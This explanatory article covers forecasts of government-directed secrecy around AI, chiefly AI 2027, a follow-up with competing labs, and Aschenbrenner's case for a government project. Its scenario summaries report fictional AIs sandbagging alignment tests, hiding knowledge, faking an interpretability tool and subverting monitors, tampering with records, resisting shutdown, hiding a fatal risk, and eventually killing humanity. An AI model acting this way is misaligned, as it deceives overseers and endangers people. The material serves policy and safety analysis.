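# Forecast scenarios of state-directed secrecy during an intelligence explosion

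## What is state-directed secrecy during an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Secrecy is state-directed when a government orders, requires by contract or enforces limits on who may know of, use or examine an AI system. In several widely read forecasts, once AI systems do most of the research, the United States government supervises, merges or takes over the leading developers, and the strongest models stay out of public view. The best known are *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, and *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

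### How AI speeds up AI research

Much of the work at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is software engineering, which means writing the code that runs experiments and trains models. The rest depends on research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, used this division in a 2026 report and found strong evidence of fast gains in engineering but less clear evidence of gains in taste.

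A model that writes good experimental code lets the same researchers test more ideas, so the next model arrives sooner and takes on more of the work. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build its successor. Progress may not keep accelerating, though. Data could run short, or gains in fields where a machine can check the answer, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. IFP acknowledges that even fully automating the research might only keep progress on its present trend.

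Forecasters express the effect as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 3, a company makes three months of algorithmic progress in one month. "Algorithms" here means the methods that turn computing power into capability, so a better algorithm produces a stronger model for the same money, or an equally strong model for less.

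Kokotajlo and colleagues' multiplier covers all the time that research takes, including the wait for experiments to finish, but it excludes growth in computing power, which they think supplies about half of current progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 3 therefore only doubles the overall pace (half of 3 plus half of 1). The multiplier is also relative to the pace of human researchers. If they would halve the cost of training a given model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but after 18 to 37 days the research would hit the limits that people would have reached in five to ten years.

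### How much of the research AI does now

By November 2026, AI systems were doing much of the engineering at the leading companies, while people still chose the research questions and supplied most of the important ideas. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

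Neither figure is strictly a progress multiplier. METR compared Anthropic's benchmark scores with the company's own past, and Rodriguez gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but outsiders can hardly test that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

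Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's models did not improve 12 times as fast. Some of the gap is probably exaggeration, since METR (2026) had warned in May that such surveys seldom produce calibrated answers. Some of it may also be because programmers who work faster still have to wait for experiments to finish.

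OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in its figure, which is that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la ...* (2026), using the same data, reports that in October the average OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day. But the researchers who did the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model, credited people with every idea they considered central. For its successor in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. Whether AI already does "most" AI research therefore depends on whether the share is measured by hours worked or by ideas contributed.

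The results are much worse when no human directs the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after a correction for slower training. The other did not improve performance at all, and both models presented random variation as progress. The test covered only one paper, and Anthropic had stronger models in-house, but it is the best public evidence that human researchers are still needed.

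Anthropic expects that to change soon. In a filing on 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it told the US securities regulator that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

### Why a developer might keep its best model to itself

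In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to deploy the most advanced systems internally first, and possibly never release some of them.

Stix and colleagues argue on economic grounds that a model able to do a researcher's job may be worth more in the laboratory than on the market, because researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. For example, a company whose AI triples its rate of research progress gains two months of lead each month over a rival with no AI help. If it sells the model, the rival's researchers can use it too, and the company loses much of that advantage. Serving customers also takes up chips that the company could use for experiments. Stix and colleagues call the result a "winner takes all" dynamic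 and think companies may cut back outside releases as it takes hold.

Companies also have a reason to release their models, because sales pay for the chips. They have gone on releasing strong ones, and it isn't clear how large the R&D multiplier would have to be before they held them back. But a gap between internal and public models already exists. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic came from three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

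A government has reason to care about this faster research because a spy who steals such a model gains the same speed.

### Five degrees of state involvement

A restriction on an AI model can come from the company, from the state or from some mixture of the two. This scale runs from least to most state involvement:

1. The company withholds a model by its own choice.
2. The company briefs officials about the model, but decides for itself what everyone else may learn.
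3. Officials write security rules into contracts and require staff to hold clearances, the government vetting that lets a person see secret information.
4. Officials share control of the company, for instance through a joint committee that decides which models run, who uses them and what leaves the building.
5. The state merges the companies into one project and pools their researchers, chips and models.

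Secrecy becomes state-directed at the third degree, when the company can no longer lift the restriction itself. Anthropic redacted METR's findings because it believed they could help other developers go faster. An official might classify the same pages for the same reason, but Anthropic is free to reverse its own redaction, while a company under a government secrecy clause needs the government's permission to publish. A direct government order has the same effect, even without a contract.

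The boundary of state-directed secrecy is not always clear. An ordinary defence contract falls outside it, because a ministry can buy cyber services from an AI company without restricting what the company says about its other models. A quiet request at a briefing is harder to classify. Officials who ask a company to withhold information haven't ordered it to do so, but the company may not feel free to refuse if it needs their help with power supplies or protection from foreign spies.

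Two terms from the debate fit on this scale. Soft nationalisation is state control of companies through contracts, orders and joint committees, without ownership. It covers the fourth degree and the stricter versions of the third. A government AI project is a national programme in which the state directs the development of the most advanced AI, through either one merged body or tightly controlled companies. Stix and colleagues mention both possibilities in a footnote and set them aside, remarking that many of their worries about internal deployment would remain. That seems right, since state control doesn't by itself make a model safer or easier to examine.

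### Who examines AI systems from outside

External scrutiny is examination of a model or research programme by people who do not answer to its developer or to the officials directing it. It ordinarily runs through seven channels:

- Customers put a released model to uses that its developer never tried, and complain in public when it fails.
- Third-party evaluators such as METR test models or read internal records with the developer's permission.
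- Public testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (for most of 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), examine models on behalf of a government.
- Publication of papers, test results and risk reports lets other researchers check a developer's claims.
- The press finds and prints what companies would have preferred not to announce.
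- Legislatures can summon executives, demand documents and pass disclosure laws.
- Whistleblowers inside a company report dangers or misconduct that their managers have kept quiet.

These channels have revealed information about models' capabilities. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks.

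They also depend on one another, and several depend on the developer's goodwill. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but companies supply the access and computing credit, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

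Some proposals would replace part of this with cleared scrutiny, which is examination by outsiders who hold security clearances and are not allowed to publish what they find. Whether an examiner counts as external can depend on how involved the state is. A government testing institute is external to a private company, but it is no longer external if the officials who direct the research also direct the institute.

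### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

Writers on this subject make three kinds of claim, often together. "The US government will probably control the leading AI company by 2030" is a forecast, which can be checked when 2030 arrives. "If China steals a leading model, Washington will put the developers under military security" is a conditional scenario, which is tested only if the theft happens. "Washington should put the developers under military security" is a recommendation, which needs reasons why the result would be good. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, for example by expecting state secrecy but thinking it would be bad.

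Kokotajlo and colleagues present *AI 2027* as a forecast that aims for predictive accuracy, not as a recommendation, although its two alternative endings make the last part closer to a pair of scenarios. Aschenbrenner predicts a government project and argues that one is necessary. IFP's report recommends setting thresholds now for dangerous kinds of automated research, and shifting resources away from that research only if a company crosses them.

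The date in the title *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence, meaning the single most likely one. Their medians, the years by which they gave even odds of it arriving, were somewhat later. A forecaster can consistently think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still put most of the probability after it.

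The story as a whole also becomes less likely with each added detail, because every detail has to come true. If a story has ten turns, each 80% likely given everything before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. This is a reason to doubt the exact sequence of events in *AI 2027*, but a much weaker reason to doubt its general direction, since a government could arrive at secrecy by many routes it doesn't describe.

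AI 2027 presents a detailed scenario because working through a whole sequence of events forces the writer to notice connections that a general statement hides, and because definite claims let readers judge years later who was right. It compares this exercise to the war games in which the US military plays out a conflict over Taiwan. One of its authors tried the same approach in August 2021. He got many things wrong, but he also foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, when AI-driven research starts to change the trends and events might run up to five times slower or faster than described. Most of the government's involvement in the scenario comes after 2026.

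## How does secrecy grow in AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, an American AI company decides in January 2027 to keep its best model to itself. By November, in one of the two endings, the president has merged its five largest American rivals into it, and a committee of executives and officials runs the combined company. The company and the state arrive at a secret government project through small steps, usually for different reasons, without anyone setting out to create one.

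### How the authors built the story

Five people published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote their material to make it more engaging.

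AI 2027 was written by predicting what would happen next, period by period from the present, until the story reached an ending. The draft was then discarded and the process repeated many times. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

This preparation supports the political steps in *AI 2027* less well than other parts. The scenario comes with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security, but not of what the government would do. The political steps therefore seem to rest mainly on the exercises and the authors' own judgement. In a footnote about the company's first defence contract, the authors say they are not at all confident that they chose the most likely kind, and that they picked one to be concrete.

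*AI 2027* favors slowing down over racing, but it doesn't recommend either ending and rejects many of the other decisions in both. In July 2026 the group behind it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 and forcing AI companies to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Axios also reports that Vice President JD Vance, who might take part in such decisions, has read the original scenario.

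### Until January 2027, a company secret

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose American rivals trail it by three to nine months. Until the end of 2026, OpenBrain keeps new models to itself only temporarily. For example, it begins using Agent-1 for its own research in late 2025 and releases the model in early 2026, after competitors' public models have matched the older Agent-0. The government has no part in that decision.

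Around the same time, OpenBrain begins citing a warning from AI safety researchers as a reason not to inform the public. The researchers had said for years that if a company used its models to speed up AI research, people would struggle to follow what was happening and work out how to make it safe. The models are also best at AI research, so outsiders fall further behind in understanding how capable AI has become.

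Late in 2026 the Department of Defense begins buying cyber services, data analysis and research from OpenBrain. The contract looks like ordinary procurement, and the company announces it quietly. In 2027 officials use the same contract to impose security rules, then clearances, and finally a joint committee, all without needing a new law.

In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if the model somehow escaped and "wanted" to survive, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2. AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision, because the company also wants to focus on its own research. A footnote gives two more reasons for the delay: further training is still improving the model quickly, and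 waiting a few months before release is common anyway. An outsider would therefore have trouble telling the delay from a normal product cycle.

Apart from Chinese spies, who have been inside the company for years, about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do:

- 200 work for OpenBrain. Of these, 140 build more capable models, 25 handle security, monitoring and control, 15 belong to teams that prepare for dangerous capabilities, 10 are executives, and 10 work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.
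- 50 work for the government: 15 at the White House, 10 each at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 at the US AI Safety Institute.

The list includes no legislators, outside evaluators or foreign officials. Even inside the silo, people who work mainly on making models more capable outnumber alignment researchers by 14 to 1.

| Model | Progress multiplier | Inside OpenBrain | Outside OpenBrain |
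| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-1 | 1.5, later 2 | Late 2025 | Released early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | 3 | January 2027 | No release described |
| Agent-3 | 4 in March, 10 by June | March 2027 | Smaller version released July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | About 50 | September 2027 | Leak reveals it in October 2027 |

### February to May: officials add their own reasons

In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute, mostly to protect itself. The company believes that only the executive branch can stop it, and expects trouble if officials find out about the model on their own. It also hopes for favours, such as less red tape, help with security, federal action to override state laws, and perhaps measures that slow its competitors.

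In AI 2027, government officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The government now has a military reason for secrecy, because a cyber weapon is less useful once an opponent knows what it can do.

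A staffer drafts a memo of options for OpenBrain, ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. The president defers to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalisation would destroy what makes the company valuable. He puts off any major step and adds security requirements to the defence contract. At this point, OpenBrain's secrecy starts to become state-directed on the five-degree scale of state involvement.

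After China steals Agent-2, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft. Because their job is to keep secrets from China, they also have reason to worry about employees who talk to journalists.

By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing. They believe the model files are now safe but worry that ideas will leak. Many of OpenBrain's research secrets are simple enough to explain in conversation, and its employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. So the contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to hold a security clearance within two months.

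Most employees get a security clearance in time. Some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their jobs or their place on the project, the sympathisers because their superiors fear they might become whistleblowers. A rule meant to prevent espionage thus also removes some of the people most likely to object from inside.

OpenBrain might have fought such a rule a few years earlier, when losing skilled researchers would have slowed it down badly. With Agent-3 writing the code, losing them slows it down much less. This is one of the more convincing mechanisms in *AI 2027*, because automation makes it easier for a company to part with its critics even if no one there is unusually secretive.

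The clearances don't achieve their main purpose, since one spy (not a Chinese national) keeps passing secrets to Beijing. The administration also has a domestic reason to be content with the secrecy. As long as OpenBrain has no plans to release Agent-2 or Agent-3, officials have some time before the models start taking people's jobs.

Britain's AI Security Institute loses its access without any order from Washington. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment, but the agreement defined deployment as external deployment. Agent-3 runs only inside the company, so OpenBrain can withhold it without breaking the agreement. Similarly, the European Union is behind because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. The British case is plausible even without an intelligence explosion, because any testing agreement that takes effect only on release has the same gap,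 and a company can use it whenever it stops releasing its best model.

### July to September: a public model and a hidden one

In July the trailing American companies release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They also press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has enough support from the president to prevent it. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper and still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

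Outside evaluators receive Agent-3-mini a week before the release. One of them trains it further on published biological data and finds that it can give amateurs alarmingly effective help with a bioweapon. OpenBrain releases the model anyway. Its safeguards hold up well while it runs on the company's own servers, but the government sees a significant chance of catastrophe if terrorists obtained the model's files.

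The evaluators do useful work in that week, but they don't stop the release, and they test only the weaker model. They have no access to the full Agent-3, which does OpenBrain's research and will help build its own successor. A member of the public could reasonably think that independent testers had just examined the company's best AI.

In August the White House realizes that AI systems now dominate AI research. It tightens chip export controls, orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections and has the company's employees wiretapped, which catches the last Chinese spy. To build goodwill in case of a conflict with China, it also gives the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance some information and limited access to separate copies of Agent-3. The alliance includes Britain, which had lost its access as a safety tester and now regains some as a military ally.

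By then the spy has told Beijing about Agent-3's design and capabilities and the plans for Agent-4. American voters don't hear of Agent-4 until October, so the secrecy measures keep the public uninformed for longer than they do China, the rival that supposedly justifies them.

The president wonders whether the AIs are on America's side and whether the military can safely rely on them. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested the models extensively and that they are fully obedient. Because so few people are cleared to know about the models, he depends heavily on the company for an answer.

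In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Researchers find signs of this, but no proof. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Other tools suggest that it often processes ideas about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team writes a memo asking for Agent-4 to be shelved. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

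### October: a leak, then a committee

Despite the dismissals in May, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. Foreign allies realise that the Americans have been showing them obsolete models. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem.

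By this point the government worries that Agent-4 is dangerous, that OpenBrain has too much power, and that AI will destroy jobs, so it takes more control. Officials amend the defence contract to create an Oversight Committee made up of the company's leaders and several government employees. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests by employees. It then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now established the necessary oversight.

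Under this arrangement, OpenBrain keeps its chief executive and its model, while the administration gains a share of the decisions and something it can report to the press. But the committee doesn't provide external scrutiny, because its members direct the research they oversee, and AI 2027 mentions no outside scientist, judge or legislator among them.

The worried researchers urge the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4, since years of progress are now happening in weeks and the whole project depends on a model they can't trust. Their less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and better monitoring while research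 continues at almost full speed.

### Two votes between the endings

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to keep using Agent-4 in one and to slow down in the other. If two members switched sides, the outcome would reverse.

In the race ending, OpenBrain tells the public that it is adding safety measures, but it applies only a few quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. The researchers who lost the debate have nobody else to appeal to. By November OpenBrain is internally using Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed to serve Agent-4's goals.

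The same committee stays in charge, but Agent-5 now shapes the evidence that reaches it. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts. The tool gives correct answers in every test, then wrongly reports that Agent-5 is harmless. The committee is delighted and grants Agent-5 more autonomy. When China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president that there is no reason to stop while America is winning. An independent group with its own access to the model might have exposed the fake tool, although AI 2027 makes Agent-5 so capable that it might have fooled that group too.

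In December powerful members of Congress, senior officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5, and by mid-2028 the public can as well. Openness no longer helps by then, because Agent-5 has already subverted the systems that monitor it and the authorities almost always follow its advice. In 2030 a successor that American and Chinese AIs designed together kills nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the leak directly affects the committee's vote, because the committee acts partly in response to public pressure. OpenBrain quickly vets several dozen of the best outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. Only about ten people in the silo had that kind of experience, so the project's expertise grows fivefold. The newcomers also bring different schools of thought, which reduces groupthink.

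The researchers soon get results by isolating frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and asking each one the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. The team concludes that Agent-4 has learned a great deal about how AI models work internally and has been hiding it. This convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down. The episode comes close to scrutiny by outsiders with security clearances, but these researchers join the project instead of reporting on it from outside.

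Their replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Its progress multiplier is 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead over China by switching to it. In November the president compensates by getting OpenBrain more computing power. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law on defence contracts whose reach here is open to dispute, to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

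The rivals' leaders agree to the merger because they want to keep some power, and because they trust OpenBrain's safety record even less than OpenBrain does. They accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they get places in the merged project. This weakens outside checks, because these companies had been competing with OpenBrain and lobbying for limits on it, and the best-informed critics in the industry now work for the project they used to criticise.

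The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Each member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so that no one can secretly use it to plot against the rest. People outside the committee learn much less. In May 2028 the project releases a small superhuman model that it has instructed, without telling the public, to improve people's feelings about AI. During that year's election campaign, the vice president describes the committee only vaguely, while his opponent demands that Congress control the AI.

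The administration releases more information over the summer, after voters grow angry that it seems to be hiding things. The committee gives both parties equal help from the AI, partly out of idealism and partly because its members fear whistleblowers. Humanity survives in this ending, and most people become much better off. But this outcome depends on the committee having admitted more experts and stopped a dangerous model in time. A small group still controls the AI, and the public has little say in who belongs to that group.

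### China centralises first

China begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026, well before the United States considers doing the same. The government first makes the companies share information, and over the following year gathers the best researchers into a collective under DeepCent. It builds a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a very large data centre and secure housing for the staff. By August 2027 DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI computing power, which is only 10% of the world's total. American officials can therefore point to a rival that is already centralised and secretive, though much smaller.

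### Assumptions that carry the story

OpenBrain's secrecy depends heavily on its lead over other American companies. It releases three major models before the endings split: Agent-1 in early 2026, a cheaper version of it late that year, and Agent-3-mini in July 2027. Each time, competitors have caught up or are about to. OpenBrain can withhold its new models from January to July 2027 because nobody else can sell anything comparable. If rivals were only a month behind, it would face pressure to release much sooner.

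OpenBrain's leaders cite their two-month lead over China as a reason not to pause in September, and the less worried researchers cite it again in front of the committee. A lead of a year would have made a pause look much less risky. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain does give up its lead, as the opponents of a pause predicted. Contrary to their expectations, it still doesn't lose, because the merger brings it so many more chips.

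The theft of Agent-2 adds to secrecy that has already begun. Before the theft, OpenBrain had withheld the model and the president had tightened the contract. The theft brings military staff into the company and makes the arms race feel real to officials. Without it, state-directed secrecy would probably have come later and in a milder form.

Much depends on the president. In February he defers to advisers from the technology industry, and in July he protects OpenBrain from regulation. A president who distrusted the company could have used the same contract to demand more outside testing. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that nobody else steps in because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. That is a reasonable guess, but the scenario doesn't argue for it at any length, and the subpoenas in October show that Congress can act once it knows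 something. The merger also needs the rival chief executives to cooperate. AI 2027 concedes that if they resisted, taking their data centres would be a political and legal nightmare.

### Three companies a month apart

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the original scenario's assumption of a single leader, since several American companies were close together at the start of 2026. OpenBrain has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. Agent-4 also fights back this time when people try to shut it down. The scenario is still set in 2027 so that it can be compared directly with the original, although its authors expect that much the same would happen in 2030 or 2035.

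Because the race is closer, companies release strong models to the public. Some executives would prefer to save their chips for research, but others prevail by arguing that they need the revenue and investment that go to whoever releases first. By June, companies everywhere are using agents that can do much of a software engineer's job. Then a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses its medicines. The model removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its records show that it had identified the risk of overdoses and didn't report it to the engineers.

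Here a customer discovers the danger, whereas in the original such a danger would probably have stayed secret within OpenBrain until someone leaked it. Protests follow in several states, and Congress passes a bill that requires the companies to give their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for security testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

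The memo about Agent-4 still leaks in October, but the president can now turn to Elaris as well as OpenBrain. He orders Elaris's model and Agent-4 to test each other, with the Department of Energy in charge. The government publishes a redacted report and gives the full version to the White House and selected congressional committees. The tests are inconclusive, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. The president still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down because he judges it more likely than not to be misaligned. In the original scenario, OpenBrain's executives were among the people who decided what to do about Agent-4.

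Other parts of the plot hardly change. Military and intelligence staff join the security teams of all three companies after a Chinese theft in the spring. In November the president again uses the Defense Production Act, this time to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. A new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders takes charge of every decision that matters for national security. AI Futures Project therefore expects competition to increase public knowledge and improve tests, but not to prevent the government from eventually concentrating AI development.

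It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from competition, because the scenario also assumes a more competent government response than in *AI 2027* and slightly easier alignment. The new law and the president's willingness to shut down Agent-4 may simply reflect the assumption about government competence. The releases are better evidence of competition's effect, because they follow from a commercial pressure that the scenario describes explicitly.

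Allies also do better. America's closest allies now receive seats on the committee and limited votes on the most important decisions, whereas Britain once lost its access because of a definition. The government is more open but still keeps a very large secret. When it signs a public treaty to restrain AI development at the end of 2027, only its most senior members know that the rival AIs have also agreed among themselves how to divide up outer space.

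## Who argues for a government AI project, and who argues against it?

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government AI project in June 2024. He predicted that the United States would start one by 2027 or 2028 and thought it would have to. A commission that reports to Congress and two security researchers have since taken up the idea, and the head of OpenAI has admitted some sympathy for it. Its opponents, who agree on little else, include people who want an international halt to advanced AI, people who fear for American democracy and people who dislike state control of industry in general.

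### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than humans). He expects the mood among officials to turn grim around 2026 or 2027, a government project to be running by 2028 at the latest, an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

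Aschenbrenner thinks the move to a government AI project will be abrupt, and compares it to the start of the pandemic. In late February 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He also compares it to the atomic bomb project. Einstein wrote to the president about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects officials to be just as late and clumsy with AI until something frightens them, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or the discovery that Chinese spies are inside the leading companies.

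He imagines the project as a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, with the Pentagon dealing with them much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It could involve legal nationalisation but doesn't have to. The companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. This is the fifth degree on the five-degree scale of state involvement, even if the companies keep their shareholders.

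In Aschenbrenner's account, Congress would know about the AI project, at least in outline. He notes in a footnote that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. He says the country probably shouldn't repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. He also expects civilian uses to follow once the danger has passed, just as Boeing built the 707 after building bombers for the Air Force.

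### What the argument needs

Several of his reasons are military. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. If he is right, the companies building superintelligence are in effect running a weapons programme.

His second worry is theft. He thinks a private company probably couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing the weights (the files that contain a trained model) if it made that a top priority. The United States would then lose its lead and the benefit of any company's caution, because the thieves could run the same model with fewer precautions. He thinks this risk alone makes a government project necessary.

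A chief executive in control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need employees' help, since AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. He argues that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that these checks have kept it from doing so. By contrast, he writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to the OpenAI board that briefly fired Sam Altman.

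Aschenbrenner rejects ordinary regulation because he thinks it would be too slow. In an intelligence explosion, he argues, someone might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, while spies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks a government would handle this better than competing start-ups would, though he isn't confident that it would handle it well.

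| Claim | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- |
| Superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage | Forecast about technology |
| Private companies can't keep it from a determined foreign state | Forecast, based on their present security |
| Officials will realise this and start a project by 2027 or 2028 | Forecast about politics |
| No chief executive should command such power | Value judgement |
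| Constitutional checks will still restrain a government that commands it | Forecast, based on history |
| The government should take charge, and sooner is better | Recommendation |

The recommendation depends on nearly all of the other claims. The claim about constitutional checks has the least support, because those checks have never had to restrain a government whose workforce and army were largely automated.

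Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but he also bases a recommendation on the forecast, arguing that if a project is inevitable, an early one is better than a late and panicked one. An early start would give officials a couple of years to improve security and learn the subject. This argument gives people who think a project can still be prevented no reason to want one.

### From an essay to official advice

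The idea reached Congress within months. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In the quoted sentence, the Commission sets the goal of getting there first but doesn't mention theft or the chain of command, which were half of Aschenbrenner's case.

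Policy didn't follow immediately. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that most policymakers in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, Harris and Harris (2025) of the consultancy Gladstone AI supplied the detail that the Commission's recommendation lacked. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and former special forces operators, and inspected data centres with the former operators. They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. One researcher told them of a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it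 did.

They also argue, as Aschenbrenner doesn't, that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, because Chinese intelligence agencies spy on American companies and American agencies don't. Some of the national security professionals they interviewed thought that China could watch an American company approach superintelligence, steal what it needed, quietly sabotage the company's further work and finish developing the technology in China.

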